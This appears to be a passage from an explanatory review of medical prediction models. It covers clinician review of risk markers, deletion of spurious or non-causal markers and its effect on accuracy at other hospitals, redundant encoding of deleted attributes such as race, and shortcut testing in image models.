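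Most of the gain came from removing a single rule, the one on which the researchers trust the clinicians' judgment least. The rule described children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. In the training data, none of them came off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later, so the model ranked the group lowest. The clinicians ranked it near the top, at 43 on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 46 (highest).

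Digitale and colleagues suspect that the wording misled the raters. The clinicians may have assumed that staff already considered these children ready for extubation, which would make a short time on the ventilator a good sign. But the 12 hours meant only that the child had been intubated for that long, and most children needed the tube for much longer. Yet the success rate for this group was 0.2 among the held-out patients at the first unit and 0.4 at the second, so the training data were misleading too, and the clinicians may have improved the model partly because they misunderstood the wording.

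The clinicians may also have overrated a long time on the ventilator. They gave poor chances to two groups of children who had been intubated for more than a week, but the model ranked both groups considerably higher. The researchers point out that the vast majority of children eventually come off the ventilator, and that a longer wait does not always make failure more likely.

Another difficulty is that the researchers' definition of success grouped failed extubations with all the periods when staff made no attempt, so, as they acknowledge, the model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to extubate. The raters worked in the same two units, so their ratings may reflect knowledge of how they and their colleagues make this decision as well as which children can breathe unaided. Knowledge of local practice would help the model predict local decisions, but it might not help the model identify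 a child who could have come off the ventilator sooner.

### Do explanations help clinicians notice a biased model?

The raters in both studies gave their judgments before learning what the data implied, but a clinician using a finished model sees its prediction while still diagnosing the patient. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a randomised trial to test whether an explanation helps clinicians recognise a faulty prediction in that situation.

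The trial included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some descriptions came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also received a saliency map (heat map) of the X-ray.

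Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia, and that its explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another model that tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients and whose heat map highlighted body fat.

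| What clinicians received | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased models, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true benefit could be zero or fairly substantial, but clinicians with the heat maps still did much worse than they would have without any model. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

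The trial is weaker evidence about how well clinicians review markers before one is deleted. Its participants were diagnosing patients, and a bright patch over the bones does not plainly show that the model associates old age with pneumonia. A panel has an easier task if it sees "age over 80" at the top of a list and knows to look for faults. The result is still a reason not to leave a doubtful marker in the model and rely on clinicians to catch the resulting mistakes at the bedside.

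Other studies have found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the further gain from heat maps was not statistically significant. The test measured how much explanations help in general, not whether they expose a shortcut.

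*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* comes closer to that question. In the study, clinicians tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. The tool's wrong predictions either made no significant difference or led participants to change correct answers to incorrect ones. Participants lost more confidence when a wrong prediction came with an explanation (an average change of −0.154, compared with −0.056 without one), but the margins of error were large.

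How well clinicians judge markers may also depend on the kind of output they are checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, hypothesizes that AI helps most when clinicians can check its output with little effort, for instance by looking at a flagged region on a mammogram, and that checking a complete diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one from scratch. On this view, clinicians would find it easier to check a named marker and its claimed direction of risk than a heat map they first have to interpret.

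A warning may also make people more critical. In three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with the help of a biased AI system, and they adopted less of its bias when they were warned about its errors. But the researchers invented the disease, the images and the AI system to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, so the experiments can't show how a warning would interact with medical expertise.

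### Signals that experts had overlooked

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a marker that matters. Since the 1920s, for example, pathologists have graded breast tumours by three properties of the epithelial cells, the cells that become cancerous. The grade leaves out the connective tissue around them, called the stroma, which also carries a useful signal.

*Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (Beck, Sangoi and colleagues, 2011) used a computer to measure 6,642 features of both kinds of tissue instead of relying on a list chosen by pathologists. The researchers trained a model on images from 248 patients in the Netherlands to predict who would be alive after five years, and tested it on 286 patients in Vancouver. Eleven features contributed robustly to the model, and three of them described the stroma.

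The team then built one model from the three stromal features and another from the eight epithelial ones. Both separated the Vancouver patients into groups with different survival, with a p-value of 0.004 for the stromal model and 0.02 for the epithelial one. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups really had the same survival. Beck and colleagues conclude that the stromal model was stronger. The two p-values alone are weak evidence for that ranking, but they support the claim that the stroma contains information the standard grade leaves out. A separate analysis of two other groups of breast tumours also linked the spatial arrangement of stromal cells to survival.

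One of the three features reflected inflammation, which researchers had already linked to poor outcomes. Another compared the borders between spindle-shaped and round cell nuclei, and nobody knew the biology behind it. A reviewer who required a medical explanation for every marker might have removed the second feature but kept the first.

The new features also had weaknesses that would matter to a cautious reviewer. Each image showed only a tiny sample of the tumour, and when a Vancouver patient had two images, the model put both in the same risk group only 69% of the time. The system also had to learn to tell stroma from epithelium. When the researchers trained that step on Dutch images alone, the model's predictions of survival in Vancouver were no longer statistically significant. Even if the signal is real, it may depend on how a laboratory prepares its slides.

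The problem is harder with knee X-rays, because the signal that clinicians overlook has no name. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, Black patients reported more knee pain than other patients, a gap of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by only 9%, so most of the extra pain seemed to come from something outside the knee, such as stress.

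A research team trained a neural network to predict each patient's pain directly from the X-ray, and its predictions accounted for 43% of the gap. They also explained more of the variation in pain among all patients (16%, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade). The network evidently used information in the images that the grade did not record. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for much less of the gap than networks trained on diverse groups of the same size.

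Other networks learned from the same collection of X-rays to predict who drinks beer, so a shortcut is an obvious alternative explanation. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) reports that a network could identify the clinical centre where one of these X-rays was taken with over 95% success. Identifying the centre would help a network predict pain if pain levels differ between centres.

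The pain researchers had checked for this. Their network's output still predicted pain after they accounted for the patient's race, income, education, body mass index and clinical centre, among other things. They also tested the network on each of the five centres in turn after training it on the other four. On average, it still explained 13% of the variation in pain and 31% of the racial gap. These figures are lower than the original ones, perhaps because the original network could recognise the centre or because it had more patients to learn from. Either way, patterns specific to the four training centres can't account for most of the result.

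The researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network was using, so clinicians had no marker to approve or reject. The evidence that the signal was sound had to come from these tests.

### A reason to investigate or a reason to delete?

The Boston study provides some support for deleting the rules that clinicians dispute. Removing the most disputed rules improved performance on later data, even though the clinicians had been wrong about many of them. A plausible reason is that several rules overlap, so removing a sound one does little harm, while keeping a spurious one can make predictions much worse once the data change. Deletion may therefore be a reasonable fallback when nobody can trace how the records were produced. But performance fell when only the least disputed rules remained, so deletion can go too far.

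Where the records are available, investigating a rule can show that the clinicians are wrong, which would keep the rules about urea nitrogen and bilirubin from being deleted. It can also lead to a better repair than deletion. Deleting the rule that exposed the false coma scores would leave the same scores in every other rule that uses them, and could remove the evidence of the fault before anyone had understood it. Once the team had found the cause, it could mark intubated patients' scores as unknown and add intubation as a marker, which would correct every rule that uses them.

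The rank difference can keep the work manageable by reducing the number of rules to investigate, as it did in Boston, from 126 to 12. For each remaining rule, developers can ask how staff recorded the markers, what the software did with missing values and which treatments the patients had received. They can also check the outcome for the same group of patients elsewhere. Digitale and colleagues did this and found that a group with a success rate of zero in the training data had a rate of 0.4 at the second unit.

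A marker that clinicians accept can still be misleading. They may consider it important for an entirely different reason than the one that makes it predictive in the model, as happened with the oxygen ratio. A panel that only approves or rejects names on a list would not detect this. Asking clinicians to estimate the risk before they see the model's prediction can expose such a marker, and can also show developers where the clinicians are wrong.

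## What does removal do to accuracy, at the same hospital and at others?

Deleting a marker usually makes a model less accurate on patients like those in its training data, because the model loses any information that the other markers lack. Deleting a marker that adds no information usually doesn't help, since the algorithm could already have given it a weight near zero. The main exception is when the dataset is small and the algorithm gives a useless marker a large weight by chance. Otherwise, deletion improves accuracy only when the model is used on patients for whom the marker has a different relationship with the outcome.

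### A worked example

Suppose that an outcome y, such as a severity score, depends on two markers:

y = x + s·r + noise

Here x is a sound sign of disease and r is a doubtful marker, such as the hour of a blood test. The number s is the strength of r's link to the outcome. It is 1 at the training hospital and can differ at others. The variables x and r and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

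With enough data, the best model for the training hospital predicts x + r. Its only error is the noise, so its mean squared error is 1. Without r, the best model predicts x and its error is r + noise, so deleting r doubles the mean squared error at that hospital to 1 + 1 = 2.

At another hospital, the link runs the other way, so s = −1. The model with both markers is now wrong by −2r + noise, which gives a mean squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. The model with x alone is wrong by −r + noise, and its error is still 2. For any value of s:

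- with both markers, the mistake is (s − 1)r + noise, and the mean squared error is (s − 1)² + 1
- with x alone, the mistake is s·r + noise, and the mean squared error is s² + 1

| Share of r's training effect that survives (s) | Error with both markers | Error with x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

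The two errors are equal when (s − 1)² = s², which gives s = 0.5. In this model, keeping r gives the smaller error as long as more than half of its training effect remains at the new hospital. A marker could therefore lose 40% of its effect and still improve accuracy. The exact threshold depends on the assumptions, especially that x can't substitute for r once r is removed.

The example simplifies a simulation that Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They compared only s = 1 and s = −1, and a different model was better in each case, as in the example.

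The pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues showed a similar trade-off. Balancing the training data lowered the AUC at the training hospitals but seemed to raise it in Indiana. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers added a very strong spurious marker to clinical data and reversed its meaning in the test data. Models with standard training relied entirely on the marker and did worse than guessing. Models trained with methods meant to handle such shifts did better, but still much worse than a model that never had the marker.

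### Do causes hold up better than other markers?

Developers rarely know s in advance. One proposal is to keep only the markers that cause the outcome, on the assumption that causes work the same way everywhere while other associations depend on local circumstances. In theory, this gives the best result under the worst possible shift, but not necessarily under a typical one.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the proposal on 16 prediction tasks, about half of them medical. For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on one group of people and tested them on held-out members of that group and on a different group. They sorted the markers using published research and advice from government institutions and a medical practitioner. They classed a marker as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the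 outcome affects the marker. A broader "arguably causal" set also included markers that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.

For diabetes, the causal markers were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure was in neither set, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

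| Outcome | Training group | New group | Markers: all / arguably causal / causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White people | People of other races | 25 / 17 / 4 |
| High blood pressure | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 18 / 14 / 5 |
| Death in hospital | Other insurance or none | Medicare | 7,491 / 1,445 / 5 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Other insurance or none | Medicare | 7,491 / 1,445 / 5 |
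| Readmission within 30 days | Admitted by other routes | Admitted through the emergency room | 46 / 42 / 5 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | More than 47 hours | 40 / 39 / 5 |
| High lead level in a child's blood | Higher family income | Lower family income | 7 / 6 / 5 |
| High use of health care | Public insurance | Private insurance only | 218 / 129 / 20 |

In all 16 tasks, models with every marker had the highest accuracy in both the familiar group and the new one, within the margins of error. Models with the arguably causal markers came second, and models with only causal markers came last. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly more from the familiar group to the new one for models with only causal markers than for models with every marker. It fell less only for death in hospital, because the models with only causal markers predicted that practically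 everyone would survive.

In the diabetes, sepsis and lead tasks, all the models, including one that gave everyone the same answer, had accuracies within about two percentage points of one another in the new group. The result is therefore better evidence that causal markers have no advantage than that the other markers help a lot.

Nastl and Hardt also deleted the non-causal markers one at a time, which is closer to what a clinician would do. Accuracy in the new group fell significantly when they removed the hospital code from the sepsis model or the state of residence from the blood pressure model. They suggest that hospitals serve populations with different risks of sepsis, and that the state reflects social and economic conditions.

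A clinician would probably have rejected the hospital code, so this result seems to count against deletion, but only when the hospitals stay the same. The new group in the sepsis task consisted of patients with longer stays, not patients from a new hospital. A hospital code can be useful in that setting and still be uninformative at a hospital that was not in the training data. None of the medical tasks tested a move to new hospitals, where traces of a site or scanner are most likely to fail as predictors.

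The only deletion that clearly helped was in a task that involved predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly. Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random selections of markers in each of 14 tasks, and in this one a few selections predicted more accurately than the full set. All of those left out the skill that the question tested. That skill affects whether a pupil answers correctly, but its distribution differed greatly between schools, so including even a cause of the outcome can make a model less accurate elsewhere.

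Nastl and Hardt do not rule out that causal reasoning helps with other data. They point to the asthma pattern in pneumonia and to Nestor and colleagues' study of intensive care records. In that study, models trained on records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital changed its information system in 2008. The models stayed fairly accurate when the researchers first used expert definitions to group different recordings of the same bodily quantity.

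### Two explanations for the result

Machlanski and colleagues reply that many of the discarded markers had almost the same relationship with the outcome in both groups. They base this on Nastl and Hardt's own plots for the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, which concerned income, public health insurance and voting. In terms of the worked example, s was still close to 1, so deleting those markers could only reduce accuracy.

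Some of the markers labelled causal had shifted the most, including race and place of birth in the income task. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured factors influenced both the markers and the outcome. They do not examine any task that predicts a medical outcome, so we don't know whether the same explanation applies to those tasks.

In their reply, Machlanski and colleagues also concede that a non-causal marker can be stable across all the places where a model will be used, and that a larger set of markers is more likely to include stable ones. They note that a model restricted to causes would have to ignore symptoms, which are effects of a disease. They also accept that a model using a spurious marker may keep its advantage after a small shift. Their argument therefore defends the theory but doesn't justify deleting every marker that isn't a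 cause.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the result to unmeasured confounders that vary from place to place. In their simplest simulation, the outcome rises with a marker within every place. But places where the confounder is high have high marker values and low outcomes, so a model trained on the pooled data learns that the outcome falls as the marker rises. Adding a second marker that reflects the confounder largely corrects this mistake, even though the second marker has no effect on the outcome.

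This gives a reason to keep some markers that seem irrelevant. A patient's postcode, for example, may stand in for unrecorded causes of heart damage, such as poverty or air pollution. The argument works only if the marker reflects the hidden factor in the same way everywhere, a condition that Reddy and colleagues built into their simulations. A postcode might meet that condition within one country, but a hospital's own ward codes probably wouldn't.

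Their evidence that hidden confounders affect real data is weaker. They estimated how much the outcome depends on the place once the markers are known, and got values between 1.9 and 2.1 for readmission, diabetes and high blood pressure. All three are yes-or-no outcomes, for which this quantity can't exceed 1 bit, so the estimates can't be right as they stand. A real change in the relationship between markers and outcome could also have other causes, such as different ways of measuring.

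### Deleting most markers or a few

Reddy and colleagues also compared the three sets of markers on eight tasks, three of them medical. The table shows the average accuracy in the new groups. The last three methods are designed to cope with shifts.

| Training method | Causal markers | Arguably causal markers | All markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
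| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREX | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the markers that have no plausible effect on the outcome, which leaves the arguably causal ones, changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +1.2 percentage points, and three of the five methods improved slightly. Keeping only the strictly causal markers lowered accuracy by another 1.8 to 6.9 points. The researchers used random settings instead of tuning each method, and they give no margins of error for these averages, so the small gains may not be real. The larger losses in the second step are consistent across the methods.

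A clinician's review resembles the milder deletion more than the stricter one. For predicting death in hospital, the stricter deletion kept only the five causal markers, which were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. No clinician would try to predict who will die in intensive care without blood pressure or any laboratory results. Clinicians also have no reason to reject a symptom just because it is an effect of the disease. In the COVID-19 study, the clinician objected to only a handful of markers.

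Suppose the outcome in the worked example depends on x and ten doubtful markers, each as strong as r. At a new hospital, nine of the markers keep their full effect and the effect of the tenth reverses.

| Model | Error at the training hospital | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten | 1 | 5 |
| Delete all ten | 11 | 11 |
| Delete only the one that reverses | 2 | 2 |
| Delete one of the other nine by mistake | 2 | 6 |

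Deleting all ten markers more than doubles the error at the new hospital, while deleting only the right one cuts it from 5 to 2. An experiment that compared only the first two rows would correctly find that deleting markers on principle does harm, but it would not test the deletion in the third row. Nastl and Hardt's main comparison is of this kind. Their random selections don't test that deletion either, because they are made without knowing which marker will fail.

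The last row shows that the effect of a specific deletion depends on the reviewer's judgment. At the training hospital, the right deletion and the wrong one reduce accuracy by exactly the same amount, so an internal test can't be used to distinguish them. The best direct evidence on specific deletions comes from the studies in which clinicians rated rules. In those studies, removing a few disputed rules reduced accuracy only a little in familiar data and improved it modestly in later or neighbouring data.

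### Ranking, calibration and subgroups

Whether removing a marker helps can also depend on how developers measure accuracy. The AUC measures only ranking, but doctors who treat everyone above a certain risk also need calibration, meaning the predicted risks match the actual ones. In the worked example, we can measure ranking by the correlation between the prediction and the outcome, and calibration by the slope, which is how much the outcome rises on average when the prediction rises by 1. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

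| s | Correlation, both markers | Correlation, x alone | Slope, both markers | Slope, x alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |

At s = 0.5, the two models have the same mean squared error, but the model with both markers ranks patients better and the model with x alone is better calibrated. Keeping r improves ranking as long as s is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A developer who checks only the AUC will therefore keep some markers that make the predicted risks worse. If the new hospital has enough data to correct the slope, the better ranking may justify keeping r.

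The slope for x alone stays at 1 because x and r are independent. In practice, deleting a marker doesn't guarantee good calibration at a new hospital, because the average risk may differ too. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model developed on hospital admissions and used in general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. Its predicted risks could be wrong whatever markers it uses.

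The 16-task study can't answer these questions because it measured accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions. If a model counts every risk below 50% as a "no", deleting a marker could change a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 40% without affecting accuracy. The researchers reached the same conclusion using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with and without the outcome. But balanced accuracy doesn't test calibration either, and for diabetes even the best models scored only around 55% on it, where guessing gives 50%.

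An average over all patients can also hide harm to some of them. Suppose the model with both markers moves to a hospital where r keeps its full effect for 80% of patients but reverses for the other 20%, perhaps because they reach the hospital by a different route. Its average error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, while the model with x alone has an error of 2 for everyone. Keeping r therefore lowers the average error but raises the error for one patient in five from 2 to 5. Butler and colleagues warn that shifts in the patient population can worsen predictions for people who already struggle to get care. Developers would have to compare the two models within each group to detect such harm.

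### Choosing markers by expected stability

If neither medical relevance nor causation reliably identifies the markers that will fail, developers can instead ask which relationships are likely to change. Butler and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the 2025 reply to Nastl and Hardt, propose a framework for doing this before a model goes into use:

1. Define the outcome, the available markers and the places where the model will be used.
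2. Draw a diagram of what causes what, and mark where the places differ.
3. Check whether enough stable markers remain for useful predictions, and whether the budget, privacy rules and available data allow other solutions.
4. Choose a strategy, such as deleting the unstable markers or adjusting for the change, and compare the candidates.

One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Its two markers are a blood or spinal fluid protein called p-tau217 and a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Both reflect the underlying loss of brain cells.

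```
brain degeneration → severe dementia
brain degeneration → p-tau217
brain degeneration → donepezil prescription ← clinic's policy
```

Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, while others prescribe it at the first signs. Suppose 60% of patients on the drug at a clinic that waits have severe dementia two years later, compared with 25% at a clinic that prescribes early. A model trained at the first clinic that relies on the prescription would greatly overestimate the risk at the second. The protein p-tau217 should have the same link to the disease at both clinics, so Butler and colleagues would keep it and drop the prescription.

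A strict rule based on causes would delete both markers, because neither causes severe dementia in this diagram. A clinician who judged only medical relevance might well keep both, because a prescription for a dementia drug is relevant to dementia.

Another example, about readmission for heart failure, shows a second way asthma can look protective. Suppose that 20% of people have severe heart failure, whether or not they have asthma, and that a specialised hospital admits only people with at least one of the two conditions. Every patient there without asthma has severe heart failure, but only 20% of those with asthma do. This difference comes entirely from the admission policy and would disappear at a hospital that admitted everyone. Unlike the explanation in the pneumonia case, this one does not require patients with asthma to get better care.

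Butler and colleagues would let a model use an unstable marker, such as donepezil, if the expected loss from keeping it is small. The same trade-off appears in the worked example, where a marker with s = 0.6 is unstable but still worth keeping. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the loss is hard to predict, and they suggest stress tests to measure how sensitive the model is to the shift. For donepezil, a developer could simulate clinics that prescribe it earlier and earlier and find the point at which the model without the prescription becomes more accurate.

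The approach depends on someone knowing that prescribing policies differ. Butler and colleagues accept that causal diagrams are often incomplete or wrong, and that some changes, such as new professional habits, are hard to represent in a diagram. Their examples illustrate the reasoning but do not compare the resulting models with models built in other ways. There is therefore not yet evidence that developers who follow the framework choose better markers than clinicians who review a ranked list.

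## Does deleting a marker end its influence?

Deleting a marker removes its column from the training data, but other columns may contain much of the same information. If those columns together predict the deleted marker, the retrained model can combine them and predict nearly the same risks for patients as before. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), a paper on discrimination by algorithms, calls this problem redundant encoding. One example is redlining, in which businesses refuse or limit financial services in certain neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or people of colour. A bank can discriminate this way without recording any applicant's race.

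### How a model rebuilds a hospital code

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 patients. Staff record the disease in 30% of patients at A and 10% at B, only because A defines it more loosely. Clinicians reject the hospital code as a marker, so the developers delete it and retrain the model. The remaining markers include two blood tests, sodium and albumin. Neither is related to the disease, but the hospitals calibrate their machines differently, so their results fall in different ranges.

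| Test | Results at A | Results at B |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 134–142 | 138–146 |
| Albumin (g/L) | 34–42 | 38–46 |

Suppose also that results are spread evenly over each range and that the two tests are independent. A sodium result below 138 can only come from A, and one above 142 can only come from B, so sodium identifies the hospital for half of the patients. Albumin identifies it for half of the rest. The retrained model can give these three-quarters of patients the same predicted risk as before, 30% or 10%. The others get the overall average of 20%.

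| Markers in the model | Patients whose hospital they reveal | AUC for the outcome | Average size of each marker's Shapley value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital code | 100% | 0.656 | 10 |
| Sodium | 50% | 0.617 | 5 |
| Sodium and albumin | 75% | 0.646 | 3.8 |
| Five tests of this kind | 97% | 0.656 | 1.9 |

With five such tests, deleting the code changes almost nothing. If a third hospital calibrates its machines like A but has a true rate of 10%, the model will still give nearly all of its patients a risk of 30%. The problem is harder to see in the new ranking, which shows five ordinary blood tests with small scores instead of one suspicious code with a large one. In a real model, the tests would also carry some information about the disease, and their scores would not show how much of their influence came from the hospital.

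### Predicting the deleted marker

Developers can check for redundant encoding by training a second model to predict the deleted marker from the remaining markers, then testing it on held-out patients. In the example, sodium and albumin together predict the hospital with an AUC of 0.97, much as the other markers in the Boston intensive care records revealed which patients were intubated. The second model should be at least as flexible as the first, or it may miss combinations that the first can use. Developers need to keep the deleted marker on file to run this check.

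Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, ran a version of this check on five non-medical datasets, including census and credit data. They did not give their models the sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, but could still recover it from the models' internal values with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.93, depending on the dataset.

Fairness through unawareness means leaving out a sensitive attribute in the hope of making a model fair. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes this as generally insufficient because proxies such as a person's location remain. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested it on four policy problems. Deletion made the models somewhat fairer in two, without removing the disparities, and made no difference in a third. In the fourth, which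 concerned the mental health of inmates, deleting race made the models slightly less fair on average.

A high AUC in the check shows that the model could reconstruct the deleted marker, but not that it does. If the marker adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome, training does not favor reconstructing it.

### Race in medical images

Developers can withhold a patient's race from an X-ray model, but the model may be able to infer it from the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from images alone. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The X-ray and CT networks could also predict race from images taken at other hospitals.

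The researchers then tested whether known differences between the groups could explain this.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |

Disease may contribute more than the table suggests, because a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. But networks recognised race even in X-rays with no abnormal findings, reaching AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95, so disease can't be the whole explanation. The scanner doesn't seem to fully explain it either, since the result held when all the training images came from one type of equipment or one hospital.

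Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the signal for race to any particular part of the image. One-ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. The networks could still predict race after a filter had removed so much structure that the team's radiologists could not tell the image was an X-ray. Cropping or blurring therefore seems unlikely to remove the information about race without also removing the signs of disease.

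The study did not test radiologists on the same task. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists to judge the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex but were barely better than guessing on race. Using the internal values of CheXzero, a general-purpose X-ray model not trained to recognise race, the researchers could identify Black patients from the same images with an AUC of 0.78.

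Race may be harder to recognise in other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately at several institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well. The researchers think the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

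### Does the model use what it encodes?

A model is said to encode an attribute if the attribute can be predicted from the model's internal values. It may do so without using the attribute, for instance because the signs of a disease happen to be more common in one group. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, introduced a way to tell the two apart. For age, it works as follows:

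1. Train a network to diagnose a condition, then train a small model to predict age from the network's internal values. A smaller error means that the network encodes age more strongly.
2. Measure unfairness, here the extent to which the network's rates of detected cases and false alarms change with the patient's age.
3. Train many more versions of the network, each of which also has to predict age. Reward some versions for succeeding at this second task and penalise others, so that they encode age more or less strongly.
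4. Check whether the versions that encode age more strongly are also less fair. If so, age is probably acting as a shortcut.

The researchers count an effect of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without making it much more accurate. Age can be a real cause of disease, so they do not treat every use of it as a fault.

They applied the test to 125 versions of a network that detects fluid around the lungs. They repeated it after dropping some training patients to widen or remove the age difference between patients with and without fluid.

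| Training data | Average age difference | Correlation between encoding of age and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced | About zero | −0.12 (not significant) |

The clearest evidence that encoding is not the same as use comes from model versions that encoded age about equally strongly, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Their performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age when the training data were balanced and by 47% when the data were biased, but a developer who measured only the encoding could not have distinguished them.

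Brown and colleagues also found that a network that detects an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. Versions of the network that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.47), and some versions were fairer than the original without being less accurate. A skin model was much less likely to detect acne in older patients, but its unfairness did not clearly depend on how strongly it encoded age. The cause might instead be that acne looks different in older patients or that the training data included too few of them.

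The acne model and the original chest model received different verdicts, but their results were similar. The correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.07) for the acne model and 0.22 (p = 0.02) for the chest model, so the verdicts depend largely on the threshold for statistical significance. The test also doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does, and it can mislead if the model versions encode age to similar degrees or if some age groups are small.

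### Removing an attribute from an image model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct approach in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 chest X-rays from Boston. They took the internal values of six general-purpose image models and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a given attribute. They then retrained a linear classifier on what was left and measured how much its AUC fell, averaged over ten kinds of finding.

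| Attribute | AUC for recognising it | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The classifier depended most on attributes strongly associated with the findings, such as heart failure, rather than those easiest to recognise. Removing race also did little for fairness. The average gap in AUC between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 afterwards. Kim and colleagues think the gap arises mainly because the findings and their frequency differ between the groups, though some of it may be chance variation in the smaller groups.

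However, the subtraction removed only what a linear formula can detect. A small neural network could still predict sex from the remaining values with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. The study therefore shows only that a linear classifier hardly used these attributes, and a more flexible diagnostic model might still use them.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a benefit when they removed linear traces of sex, race and age together and then used a small neural network for diagnosis. They measured unfairness by comparing how often ill patients in different groups were called healthy. With one image model, this error was 16.7 percentage points more common in patients under 40 than in the largest age group, and the removal reduced that gap to 5.4 points. With another, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. These figures are averages of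 only three training runs.

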